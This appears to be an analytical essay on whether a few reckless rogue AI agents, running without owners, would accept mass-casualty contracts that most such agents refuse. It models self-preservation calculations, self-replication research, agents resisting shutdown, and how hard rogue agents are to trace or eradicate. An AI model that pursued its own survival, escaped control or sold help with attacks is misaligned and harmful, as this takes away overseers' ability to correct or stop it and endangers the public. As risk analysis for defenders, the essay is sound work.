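# Whether a few reckless AI agents would take contracts that most rogue agents refuse

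## Rogue AI agents and the market they might sell in

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps. It reads web pages, writes and runs code, sends messages, spends money and corrects itself as it goes. Almost every agent in use has an owner, a company or person who starts it, pays for its computers and can switch it off. Here, a rogue agent means an AI agent that runs without any human able or entitled to direct it or shut it down.

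Such an agent would have to pay its own bills, so it might sell its work. Most buyers would want ordinary things, but a few might want help with a massacre. There is fairly good reason to expect a rogue agent to refuse those few, even if it has no moral objection. If investigators traced a mass killing to AI agents, the response could wipe out the seller and perhaps every other rogue agent. It is less clear how much this protects anyone, because each agent decides separately and a client who is refused can ask another.

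Agents are hard to count because software copies easily. A copy is one running instance of an agent. A lineage is all the copies descended from one starting agent, including any changes they have inherited. Suppose an agent rents two more machines and starts itself on both. There are now three copies in one lineage. If one of the three retrains itself on new data and later launches fifty more, those fifty carry the change but still belong to the same lineage. The rogue population is all rogue agents running at one time, across all lineages. A mass-casualty client is a person or group that wants to pay for help in killing large numbers of people.

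Whether an agent is rogue depends on control, not motive. A terrorist who runs a model on a server in his basement has a dangerous agent, but it isn't rogue because he can unplug it. A harmless agent that designs posters for money is rogue if nobody can regain control of it.

### Why an agent without an owner needs income

Large language models run on specialised processors, which need power and cooling, and somebody pays for all of it by the hour. An agent without an owner could steal computing power, but the owners of the machines may notice. It could also use money that somebody gave it at the start, but that would run out, while earnings can continue indefinitely.

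Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, therefore build their account of such systems around paid work. In their account, an agent earns revenue online, for example by designing posters, spends it on cloud computing to launch a new instance of itself, and revises its strategies. They see agents becoming more reliable at making decisions over a whole task, and cite a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote with minimal human guidance. They also see agents gaining realistic ways to make money, and cite people who had begun to use agents such as OpenClaw for trading and freelance work. This second piece of evidence is weaker, because these experiments are some way from steady profit and the agents have owners who can top up the account when a trade goes wrong.

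Suppose one copy of a rogue agent costs *k* dollars a day to run and earns *r*. If *r* is below *k*, savings of *S* dollars last *S*/(*k* − *r*) days, and then the copy stops. If *r* is above *k* and launching another copy costs *F*, the surplus pays for one after *F*/(*r* − *k*) days. To take invented numbers, a copy that costs $20 a day, earns $25 and needs $100 to launch another can do so after 20 days. If it earned only $15 a day and had $100 saved, it would run out of money in 20 days. An agent with such a thin margin would value a large single payment very highly. A contract worth $100,000 would keep that copy running for 5,000 days, or nearly fourteen years, with no other income. A client planning a mass-casualty attack could therefore tempt an agent that has no interest in killing anyone.

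Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on agents that escape control, argues that a capable agent with a long-running objective has reason to protect its computing power, money, credentials and copies, because losing them would get in the way of the objective, whatever it is. This reasoning applies even if the agent is not conscious and does not fear death. The essay forecasts that such agents will answer to humans only partly, if at all, for instance by providing services for pay.

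The cycle of earning and copying gives a rogue agent no reason to turn away one client rather than another, because a poisoner's money buys the same computing time as anyone else's. If an agent does refuse the poisoner, the reason has to come from its training or from its estimate of what would happen to it afterwards.

### What exists in late 2026

By early November 2026, nobody had publicly identified a self-supporting population of rogue agents. There were warnings, one or two commercial claims and some laboratory results.

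The most prominent of the recent warnings is "Sovereign Agents", a report that Ben Hayum wrote with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in autumn 2026. Hayum distinguishes persistent agents from sovereign ones. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, a Romanian news article on the report, persistent agents slip out of control during a task, while sovereign agents pursue their own survival without end, obtaining computing power, replicating across networks and resisting attempts to stop them. Hermes (2026), in *Guilty On Two Counts*, a blog post that an AI agent wrote about the report, distinguishes the two by their goals: a persistent agent still has a fixed task that could be finished, while a sovereign agent has an open-ended one.

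A sovereign agent would need a way to earn money, because its goal is to keep going and it will always have another bill to pay. An agent with a task that ends has no use for money once the task is over. Hayum places the summer's escapes from company evaluations among the persistent cases. At least in the best-known escape, the agents also don't meet the definition of a rogue agent given above, because the OpenAI agents of July 2026 ran throughout on OpenAI's own machines and somebody there could have cut the power.

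Digi24 lists three ways, taken from the report, that an agent could become sovereign. Someone might instruct it to survive, someone might give it a task so long or hard that it never finishes, or the agent might conclude that continuing to exist is the best way to carry out its mission. Only the first requires a person who wants a sovereign agent, since the other two could follow from ordinary instructions given carelessly to a capable system.

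Hermes also lists seven capabilities from the report. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep its own hosting going and revise its own directives. The other five capabilities are acquiring resources, growing a distributed population, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. A blog by an AI agent is a weak authority on its own, but the list overlaps heavily with one Qu and colleagues drew up months earlier. Hyperdimensional summarises their list as operational independence, the ability to pay for computing and other essentials, presence on several providers' machines at once, and the ability to adapt. An agent that can't secure its own computing doesn't qualify under either list.

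The nearest thing to a product of this kind is Conway, a platform launched in February 2026. According to Digi24's account of the report, Conway's developers claimed to have created an AI that could secure the resources for its own existence, reproduce and evolve without human intervention. A developer's claim at launch is poor evidence that any agent covered its costs for long, and Hayum notes that agents' abilities were still limited then, though they have advanced considerably since. Conway does show that some people want to build sovereign agents and will do so openly, so an account of how rogue agents might arise need not assume that one escapes from a laboratory.

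An agent can also become hard to stop without being especially clever. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, an academic paper that came out months before the think tank's publication of the same title, examine agents on decentralised infrastructure, meaning computing and payment networks that no single company runs. An agent there can hold the cryptographic keys to its own funds. Hu and Rong argue that the network gives such agents an ability to keep running and control resources that nobody can override. They attribute the loss of control to somebody's choice of where to run the agent. A mediocre agent there might be harder to switch off than a brilliant one in a company's data centre.

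### The evidence on copying

Self-supporting agents would form a market with many sellers only if they copied themselves or people kept launching new ones. Researchers have directly tested whether agents can copy themselves.

The earlier baseline is RepliBench, published in April 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It breaks replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), setting the model up on new computers and staying there. The best system tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half of the time on 15 of 20 families of tasks when it had ten attempts at each, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a deployment running robustly, and the institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating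 on their own. Those two weaknesses matter most for earning a living, because a seller often has to pass an identity check to get paid and has to keep running to serve its next customer.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, later reported that the success rate of agents in its tests at copying themselves to other machines rose from 6 to 81 percent in one year. However, the machines were weakly defended, and the researchers had told the agents to attack them. The results therefore don't show how often an agent would try this unprompted, and they show little about how it would fare against a well-run data centre. Palisade's percentages also aren't directly comparable with RepliBench's, because the tasks differ. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* mentions in passing that experiments at Anthropic also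 showed agents setting up a model on different hardware and replicating across a network. This is consistent with Palisade's findings, but one line in a news story is weak evidence.

Earlier agents only partly succeeded at copying themselves, but agents can now often do it in favourable conditions. Paying for the copies month after month is a separate ability, and none of these tests measured it from beginning to end. If an agent earns nothing, somebody will eventually evict it from every machine it has spread to, however many there are.

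### A picture of a mixed population

The most detailed attempt to describe what the sellers would be like, if there were many of them, is a piece of fiction with forecasts attached. Ånestrand (2025) wrote an alternative branch of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which AI systems begin to replicate without human oversight. In his version, the first wave comes in mid-2026, after somebody openly releases a sufficiently capable model. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately send out copies with a mission and some cryptocurrency to start on. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026, and about a million by early 2027.

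Ånestrand divides the 100,000 agents by goal. Seventy percent earn money, legally and illegally. Most of these pay into accounts belonging to the people who launched them, while others earn only to make more copies of themselves. Twenty percent conduct cyberwarfare and started with resources from states. Seven percent have miscellaneous goals, from helping as many people as possible to spreading some message. The last 3 percent have destructive goals, either because a curious or malicious person gave them those goals or because they damaged their own ethical constraints while retraining themselves. All four groups put some effort into raising money. An entity that may be human or AI opens the "Black Box", a freelance marketplace for rogue agents on the dark web.

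These shares are Ånestrand's guesses. They aren't based on any survey or experiment, and there was no population to count when he wrote in May 2025. His date for the first wave, mid-2026, has passed with no public sign of 100,000 rogue instances or of any self-supporting wave. A population of the size he describes, with many members living by illegal means and governments assembling teams to hunt them, could hardly have gone unnoticed, though a small and quiet one could have. His cyberwarfare group, which begins with state projects, looks less far-fetched than it did. Tom's Hardware, relaying an October 2026 report in The Intercept, describes an early-stage US Army programme of about this kind, which would develop self-replicating agents for operations in adversaries' networks. These agents are not meant to be rogue, since the Army would set their triggers and rules of engagement and they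 would delete themselves afterwards.

His reasons for these proportions are more useful than the proportions themselves. In his account, agents that earn money dominate because people fund them at the start and because agents that only earn money multiply faster. Destructive agents stay rare because governments and AI companies go after the most harmful ones first. They never disappear, because finding all of them is extremely difficult and agents from the other groups keep turning destructive. If he is right, a rogue population would have a small dangerous fringe that enforcement could shrink but not eliminate. Three percent of 100,000 agents would be 3,000 destructive agents, and if the share held at a million, there would be 30,000.

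The 3 percent is the share of agents with destructive goals, not the share that would sell to a mass-casualty client. Agents with destructive goals hardly need paying; in the scenario they approach terrorist groups themselves and offer support, although at first they lack the skill to help much with weapons of mass destruction. The argument here concerns reckless sellers, agents willing to accept a contract that most agents in the population would refuse. A reckless seller wants the money and may have no destructive goal. Such agents are more likely to be found among the 70 percent, many of which already break the law for income, but the scenario's four shares give no estimate of how many of those would accept such a contract.

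The scenario also includes a case that counts against the market's importance. A terrorist organisation that begins work on a biological weapon in early 2027 runs a leaked model on its own small cluster and hires nobody. A client with a capable model and the hardware to run it doesn't need sellers, so restraint among rogue agents makes no difference. The market matters for clients who lack the model, the hardware or the skill to use them, and it would matter much more if rogue agents became better than anything clients could run themselves.

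### The argument in four steps

For clients who do have to buy, the case for worry goes as follows.

1. Most rogue agents would refuse a mass-casualty client. The payment is finite, and the response to an attack might destroy the agent that took it. This step grants the optimist nearly everything and asks for no goodwill from the agents, only some concern for their own survival.

2. Agents differ. They would descend from different models, carry different changes and stand at different distances from running out of money. A contract that looks ruinous to one might look acceptable to another that has a week of computing left.

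3. The client needs only one. A refusal costs the client some time, and perhaps some risk of exposure, but it doesn't withdraw the offer. The typical agent's judgement then matters much less than the judgement of the most reckless agent the client can reach.

4. Further refusals by the cautious majority therefore can't close the gap, and something has to act on the willing few. Other rogue agents might do it, since they could die in the response to an attack they had no part in, by preventing, exposing or punishing such contracts. Otherwise the work falls to human defenders, who would have to stop the client or reach the willing seller first, perhaps by posing as clients themselves.

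## Why a self-interested agent would usually refuse

Suppose a client planning a mass-casualty attack offers money to a rogue agent that has no moral view of the matter. The agent wants the payment, but it also wants to survive. Whether it accepts depends on how much the client offers, how likely the work is to destroy the agent, and how much the agent has to lose.

### The acceptance condition

Call the payment *B*. Let *q*, the targeted loss, be the probability that taking the contract costs this particular seller its existence. Let *V*, the survival value, be what continued existence is worth to the agent, in the same units as the payment. The expected loss is *q* times *V*, and a self-interested agent accepts only if

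*B* > *qV*.

Suppose a client offers 10 to an agent with a *V* of 100. If *q* is 0.02, the expected loss is 2 and the agent accepts. If *q* is 0.3, the expected loss is 30 and it refuses. The break-even *q* at this price is 0.1, so the agent may refuse a job even when it thinks it would probably get away with it.

The form of this reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if the utility he expects from it exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources in some other way. Suppose the offence brings an income *Y*, the chance of conviction is *p*, and the punishment is as bad as losing a sum *f*. The offender's expected utility is then

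*pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*),

where *U* turns money into utility. If utility rises in simple proportion to money, this comes to *Y* − *pf*. Someone with nothing better to do would commit the offence whenever *Y* is greater than *pf*, which is the acceptance condition in other letters. In Becker's account, some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, while their basic motivation may be the same. Likewise, a reckless seller may differ from other rogue agents only in its numbers.

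The analogy is imperfect because a convicted fraudster may still have his money after prison, while an agent that no longer exists can't spend anything. If the payment is lost along with the seller, the condition becomes (1 − *q*)*B* > *qV*. With *V* at 100 and *q* at 0.3, the lowest acceptable payment rises from 30 to about 43. The simpler form is close enough when *q* is small and exact if the payment goes to other copies that the agent cares about.

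### Why mass killing raises the risk

A seller is lost only if investigators trace the work to it and somebody then eliminates it. If the chance of tracing is 60 percent and the chance of elimination after that is 50 percent, *q* is 0.3.

Governments would try much harder to trace the seller after a massacre than after a fraud, and a small online fraud may get no investigation at all. Becker cites American figures for 1965, when public spending on police and courts averaged about $500 for each reported offence across seven major felonies, and almost $1,000 for each murder. That is only about twice as much, but a mass killing is many murders under one investigation. At the 1965 rate, a thousand deaths would justify spending about a million dollars, and a government that feared a second attack would spend more.

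Exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, provide some evidence about that fear. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a two-hour game in which current and former officials, analysts and outside researchers played the president's senior security advisers. In the game's scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. They also wanted to know who was responsible before almost anything else, because China, terrorists and a rogue agent would each require a quite different response.

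This role-playing game supports the view that a state would put tracing first, but it is weak evidence of what a government would do, and its agents were attackers with no known motive rather than hired help. It also doesn't show that tracing would succeed, and the players asked for better ways to attribute attacks by AI. A seller's client may also be an investigator in disguise, and that possibility raises *q* before any attack takes place.

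### What the agent would give up

For an agent that earns a living, the value of survival includes all its future income. Suppose an agent earns *s* dollars a day after paying for its computing, and each day it has a probability *h* of ending for some unrelated reason. It can expect to last about 1/*h* more days, so its future income is worth roughly *s*/*h*. If *s* is $500 and *h* is 0.001, that is $500,000. If *q* is 0.3, the expected loss is $150,000, so the agent should refuse a contract worth $100,000.

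A poor agent has much less to lose. The copy in the earlier example cleared only $5 a day, so on the same assumptions its future income is worth $5,000 and its expected loss is $1,500, far less than an offer of $100,000. If such agents cared only about money, most of a poor population would accept, and the first step of the argument would fail.

There are two reasons to think that survival value is often higher than present income suggests. First, an agent that reinvests its surplus can grow. If each copy pays for another every 20 days, one copy becomes 1,024 after 200 days, with a combined surplus of more than $5,000 a day, provided there is enough work for them all. There may not be, since many agents competing for the same online jobs would push prices down towards the cost of running an agent. Second, for an agent with an open-ended goal, no contract makes up for losing every future chance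 to pursue that goal. The claim that most agents would refuse depends on either such growth or such goals being common.

An agent without scruples can also choose crimes that are less risky for it. Suppose a fraud pays 1 and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of elimination. Thirty frauds pay 30 and carry about a 3 percent chance of elimination in total, for an expected loss of about 3. A mass-casualty contract that also pays 30, with a *q* of 0.3, has an expected loss of 30. When Becker compares an offence with other uses of the offender's time, he counts illegal as well as legal income among the alternatives. He also expects offences to fall when legal work pays better. If the same holds for rogue agents, a population that can live on ordinary work would be less dangerous than one that can't.

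These contracts would usually bring an agent little money, because few groups have ever tried to kill strangers on this scale, and many of the people who might want to are individuals or small circles with little to spend. An agent that refuses them gives up almost no lifetime income, since the next such offer may never come. But some clients could have more money. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, was well funded, though it relied on its own members for the work. A group with similar funds and no chemists of its own could offer an agent much more than any of its ordinary work pays.

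### When the balance tips towards accepting

An agent whose funds are about to run out has little to lose. Suppose the agent with a *V* of 100 has a week of computing left and only a one-in-ten chance of finding other income. Its prospects are now worth 10, so at a *q* of 0.3 its expected loss falls from 30 to 3, and it accepts the payment of 10 that it would have refused a month earlier. If the payment is also large enough to keep it running, accepting at the same *q* raises its chance of survival from 10 percent to 70 percent. It would accept unless *q* were above 0.9.

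Gambling to survive in this way changes what can deter an agent. People with experience of the courts often hold that the certainty of capture deters offenders more than the severity of the sentence. Becker showed that in his model this is true only of offenders who prefer risk, meaning that they would choose a gamble over a sure thing with the same average result. He cites estimates from American states in which certainty also had the larger effect for seven felonies. Those estimates are for humans, but an agent close to ruin would behave like a risk-preferring offender, because it has almost nothing left to lose and could recover everything by winning. Threatening a harsher penalty would hardly deter it, but raising the probability of capture might, though in this example the probability would have to be very high.

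However, insolvency doesn't have to be the end of an AI agent. Storing an agent's files costs far less than running them, so an agent that expects someone to restart it could shut down and wait. It could also move to a smaller, cheaper model, or try fraud first. A desperate agent is therefore most dangerous when these options have failed, or when the large offer arrives before it has tried them.

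Some agents would accept because they care little about the future. If the agent with a surplus of $500 a day discounted each further day by 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, its future would be worth $50,000 to it, a tenth of the earlier figure. The expected loss at a *q* of 0.3 would be only $15,000, so it would take the $100,000. An ordinary deadline could cause such impatience. An agent that has to finish a task by Friday, and wants nothing afterwards, has no reason to turn down money on Thursday because of what investigators may do in a month.

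An agent can also get *q* wrong. If the true figure is 0.3 and the agent believes it is 0.05, it calculates an expected loss of 5 instead of 30 and accepts a payment of 10. If its estimate is too high, it only loses a sale. Mistakes are likely because nobody has publicly traced a mass killing to a rogue agent that sold its help, so an agent would have to estimate *q* from human cases or published opinion.

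### Losing a copy and losing a lineage

A rogue agent with many copies can be reckless even if it cares a great deal about survival, because losing one copy doesn't end the lineage. If a lineage worth 100 has 50 equal copies, each is worth 2. An agent that cares about the lineage, and expects investigators to find only the copy that did the work, has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, so it would accept nearly any offer.

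The comfort disappears if finding one copy leads investigators to the others. Copies of one lineage may share a model, payment accounts and habits of work. Let *r* be the probability that defenders who eliminate the seller go on to eliminate all its relatives too. The expected loss to the lineage is then

*q*(2 + 98*r*).

With *q* at 0.3, this is about 3.5 when *r* is 0.1 and about 15 when *r* is 0.5. For a payment of 10, the decision changes when *r* is roughly a third. To deter an agent with many copies, defenders would need to be able to trace other copies from the first one they catch.

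A copy that is indifferent to its lineage counts only its own loss, however likely it is that the 49 other copies will be lost with it. If it also expects to run out of money soon, it will accept a contract that the others would want it to refuse. The client deals with only one copy, and nothing guarantees that this copy will consult the others.

### Whether the threat of eradication is credible

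This argument assumes that defenders could eliminate a rogue agent once they knew about it. Some writers on AI risk doubt this, at least once the population of rogue agents is large and varied. If an agent can switch between different companies' models, or fall back on a downloadable one, no single company can cut it off. If agents of many kinds do this, no single measure would work against them all. An agent that believed this would have less reason to refuse, because its *q* would be small however angry the attack made people.

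RAND's work gives these writers some support. Many players in Smith and colleagues' exercise thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue agent had spread as widely as it had in the scenario. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice, and finds none of them reliable. The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 detonations. Many buildings would shield the computers inside them, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack. The second, shutting down the internet, would cripple essential services and would probably be incomplete because the network has many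 alternative routes. The third, a specialised AI that hunts the rogue one, is speculative and might itself escape control.

But Vermeer was asking how to defeat a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity as a whole. The acceptance condition requires only a fair chance of removing one seller. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or coerce an AI, which are the measures that matter most against a single seller. A seller also has to deal with a client and receive a payment, which gives investigators somewhere to start. Freezing its money could seriously damage a self-supporting agent of the kind that Qu and colleagues describe, even if some copies were never found. As long as only a few companies make models good enough for long jobs, those companies can refuse to serve an agent they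 have identified.

The doubts still matter because *q* depends on elimination as well as tracing. If the chance of tracing stays at 60 percent but the chance of eliminating a traced seller falls from 50 percent to 10, *q* drops to 0.06. The expected loss for the agent with a *V* of 100 then drops to 6, and it accepts the payment of 10. Deterrence also depends on what the agent believes, and an agent can read Vermeer's paper. On present evidence, a threat to eradicate every rogue agent is not very credible, while a threat to remove a particular seller is more plausible but untested. The prospect of a general crackdown adds a different kind of loss, shared by agents that took no part.

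### Refusal that does not depend on the price

Developers train many language models to refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction, and a rogue agent built on such a model may keep that refusal after it escapes. A trained refusal does not depend on *B*, *q* or *V*. An agent that keeps it will refuse whether it is rich or nearly bankrupt, even if it is sure that nobody would catch it.

Trained refusal has a rough parallel in people. Becker lists greater law-abidingness, due for example to "education", among the things that would reduce crime. In his model this is one influence among several, so a large enough gain could outweigh it. Some trained refusals may also give way under enough pressure. Others may work as a flat rule, so the agent never weighs the offer.

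A client can't tell from one refusal whether an agent is acting out of self-interest or following a firm rule. An agent that expects to lose 30 by accepting and an agent with a firm rule both decline a payment of 10. If the client then offers 40, only the first accepts. Defenders can give self-interested agents more reason to refuse by making capture more likely, but this doesn't affect an agent that would refuse regardless. That agent becomes a concern only if something removes its training, and its answer then depends on the payment and the risk, as a self-interested agent's does.

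## How the chance of one acceptance grows with the number of sellers

Suppose self-interest and training together leave only one rogue agent in a thousand willing to take a certain contract. A client who asks a single agent will almost certainly be refused, but one who can ask a thousand agents will probably find one that accepts.

Call *p* the probability that a given agent accepts. It refuses with probability 1 − *p*, and two agents that decide independently both refuse with probability (1 − *p*)². For *N* such agents, the probability that all of them refuse is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability that at least one accepts is

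1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at 0.001, the chance that at least one seller accepts is about 10 percent for 100 sellers, 63 percent for 1,000 and over 99.9 percent for 10,000. It passes one half at about 700 sellers. When *p* is small, the chance depends almost entirely on *N* times *p*, the average number of willing sellers. If a training method made every agent ten times less likely to accept, a tenfold growth in the population would therefore cancel the improvement. In Ånestrand's scenario, the population grows that much in a few months.

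The agents need not all have the same *p*. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general form to estimate how often a widely used model will misbehave. If agent *i* accepts with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Many small probabilities can add up to a large chance of one acceptance in this formula, but much of the risk often comes from the few largest. Take 1,000 agents whose average *p* is 0.001. If they all have the same *p*, the chance of at least one acceptance is 63 percent. If 998 would never accept and the other two would accept half the time, it is 75 percent. If 999 would never accept and one always would, it is 100 percent. For a given average, differences between agents therefore raise the client's chance of an acceptance. These differences are also hard to find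 by testing. If one agent in a thousand is willing, a researcher who tested 100 would get only refusals about nine times in ten.

### Copies that decide alike

A thousand sellers may not make a thousand separate decisions. Suppose they belong to ten lineages of 100 copies each, and all the copies in a lineage give the same answer. The client then gets only ten independent answers, and the chance of at least one acceptance falls from 63 percent to about 1 percent. The average number of willing copies is still one, but there is a 99 percent chance that none are willing and roughly a 1 percent chance that a hundred are, in which case catching one seller leaves ninety-nine others.

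Real copies would probably be neither identical nor independent. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found that ten agents running the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, or about 2.2 at the lower correlation they measured between different model families. They used a standard formula for the effective number of independent agents,

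*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between two agents' errors. They measured mistakes on factual questions, though, and not willingness to take a contract.

The effective number of 1.4 also shouldn't go into the formula for at least one acceptance. It measures how well a crowd's errors cancel out when you average its answers, but a client needs only one seller to accept. A population can be mostly uniform and still contain enough unrelated sellers to make an acceptance much more likely. Suppose 1,000 sellers form two lineages, one of 816 copies and one of 184. Two random sellers share a lineage about 70 percent of the time, so the average correlation is about 0.7. There are only two separate decisions, and the chance of an acceptance is 0.2 percent. If 837 sellers instead form one lineage and the other 163 are all unrelated, the average correlation is still about 0.7, but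 there are 164 separate decisions and the chance is 15 percent.

Separate lineages may not be independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three different companies.

### Sellers out of reach and sellers who can't do the work

A client who can reach only 50 of the 1,000 independent sellers has about a 5 percent chance of an acceptance. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, explained why finding the right trader can be so expensive, using the example of selling a used car by asking around. Fewer than one family in a hundred would be a possible buyer, so each real price quotation would cost more than a hundred times as much to get. At a *p* of 0.001, a mass-casualty client would have to approach 1,000 agents on average for each willing one.

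Each approach to an agent may also expose the client. If the chance of exposure is 0.5 percent each time, exposure is five times as likely as acceptance. The client then finds a willing seller before being exposed only about one time in six, even if there are millions of agents to ask.

Stigler described how ordinary traders make it easier to find each other. Medieval markets forbade trade outside their bounds so that buyers and sellers would meet, and later traders used classified advertisements and specialised dealers. A marketplace for rogue agents, like the one Ånestrand imagined, could raise the number of sellers a client can reach from 50 to thousands, even if the number of agents stayed the same. Limited reach also protects less well against many clients than against one. If twenty clients each reach a different 50 sellers, the chance that at least one client succeeds is back at 63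 percent.

Some willing sellers will be unable to do what the client wants. If only one in five is competent, the chance that an agent is both willing and competent is 0.0002, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent sellers is both is about 18 percent. The competent share could be even lower among desperate agents, since some will be short of money because they are bad at their work.

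These corrections compound. Suppose a client reaches 50 unrelated sellers, and one in five of the willing ones is competent. The client then has about a 1 percent chance of success. If the 50 are copies from five lineages, and the copies in each lineage all make the same decision and succeed or fail together, the chance is 0.1 percent. *N* should therefore count only independent, reachable and capable sellers, which could be a tiny fraction of the rogue population. That number could also rise suddenly if somebody opened a marketplace or released a better model.

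### When nobody knows *p*

No one has measured *p*, and treating a guess as a known figure makes the result look too certain. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) describes the same mistake in estimates of the number of civilisations in the galaxy. In its toy example, the best guess for each of several factors is 0.1, but the true value could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the best guesses makes an empty galaxy seem nearly impossible, but it isn't very surprising once the calculation includes the uncertainty.

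Suppose there is an even chance that *p* is 0.002 for rogue agents and an even chance that training has made it exactly zero. The average is still 0.001, but the chance of an acceptance among 1,000 independent sellers is 43 percent, compared with 63 percent if *p* were known to be 0.001. Among 10,000 sellers it is 50 percent instead of over 99.9 percent, and adding more sellers can't raise it above 50 percent.

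Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled how long a civilisation survives once many people have the means to end it. His model gives humanity a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with optimistic psychological and social values. He drew on medical publications for the biotechnology in the model, but had to assume the psychological and social values. The formula for rogue agents has the same weakness, since it shows how a large population magnifies a small *p* but not whether *p* is above zero.

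### The lowest price

So far the payment has been fixed. Each agent has a reservation price, the lowest payment it would accept. For a self-interested agent, this is its expected loss, *qV*. At any given payment, *p* is the share of agents whose reservation prices are below it, so a richer client, who can offer more, faces a higher *p*.

The client needs only the cheapest seller. Suppose reservation prices lie evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that one agent's price is above *x* is 1 − *x*, so the chance that all *N* prices are above *x* is (1 − *x*)^*N*. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the average lowest price,

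1/(*N* + 1).

The lowest price averages 0.5 with one seller, 0.1 with nine and 0.01 with 99. Stigler gives the same result and points out that the gains from searching diminish. Going from one seller to nine saves the client 0.4 on average, while asking ninety more saves only another 0.09.

Assuming that prices are evenly spread overstates how easily the client can find a low price, because it implies that some agents would work for almost nothing. Stigler made this assumption to keep the algebra simple and didn't think the evidence strongly supported it. If prices instead follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the lowest of ten prices averages about 85 and the lowest of 1,000 about 68. If no agent would accept less than 50, adding more sellers can't bring the price below 50.

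The client may have to pay more than the lowest reservation price. A willing seller that knows it is the only one can hold out for nearly everything the client has. If there are two, the client can have them underbid each other until the one with the higher reservation price drops out. The payment then falls to about the second-lowest reservation price, which averages 2/(*N* + 1) when prices are evenly spread. Such competition requires a larger population than a single acceptance does. With *p* at 0.001, 1,000 independent sellers have a 63 percent chance of including at least one willing seller, but only a 26 percent chance of including at least two. With 10,000 sellers, both are nearly certain, and clients with much less money could afford to buy.

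Cheats can also offer low prices, because an agent that plans to take the money and do nothing runs less risk than one that does the work. A client who picks the cheapest offer may well get nothing.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if all rogue agents had the same aims and savings, some might accept because each has to guess the risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar problem among people who all mean well. In one of its examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the harms and goes ahead, which affects the whole world. The unilateralist's curse is this tendency of a group to act too often when any one member can act alone.

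In their model, an initiative has a true value *W*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of *N* agents estimates this value as *W* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If *F*(*d*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *d*, an agent wrongly approves a harmful initiative with probability 1 − *F*(−*W*). This probability replaces *p* in the formula for at least one acceptance. When *W* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a 16 percent chance of approving. The chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent with four agents and 97 percent with twenty. Whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which tends to exceed the true value by more as the group grows, even though no individual is biased and the average estimate would usually be about right.

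For rogue agents, the uncertain quantity is *q*, the chance that the contract destroys the seller. In the earlier example, an agent accepts the payment of 10 if it thinks *q* is below 0.1, while the true figure is 0.3, so the agents most likely to accept are those that most underestimate the danger to themselves. If agents' estimates scatter around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.065, about one agent in a thousand will accept. If the scatter is twice as wide, 6 percent will, and a client who reaches only 50 independent sellers has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one who accepts. A wide scatter is plausible because agents have no past cases to learn from.

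Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, prove that the chance of somebody taking a mistaken action approaches certainty as *N* grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the action's true value is too low for even the largest error to make it look worthwhile. In that case the chance stays at zero, as it would if a trained refusal held without exception.

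### Mistakes and different aims

The curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated the item's value and so overpays. Rogue agents are more like bidders in an auction than like well-meaning governments, because each seller is looking after itself. An agent that wins a contract by underestimating *q* has charged too little, but most of the harm falls on the client's victims.

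An agent with different aims or less to lose may accept without making a mistake, as the nearly bankrupt agent did when its expected loss was only 3. The 2013 paper says in a footnote that a self-interested agent may harm the common good either because its interests differ from everyone else's or because it overestimates what it will gain.

Better evidence would deter only agents that accept by mistake. If defenders published convincing proof that *q* was 0.3, an agent that had guessed 0.05 would refuse, but the nearly bankrupt agent would still accept. If the evidence instead showed that defenders rarely eliminate sellers, agents that had refused out of exaggerated fear would begin to accept.

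### Whether the proposed remedies suit rogue agents

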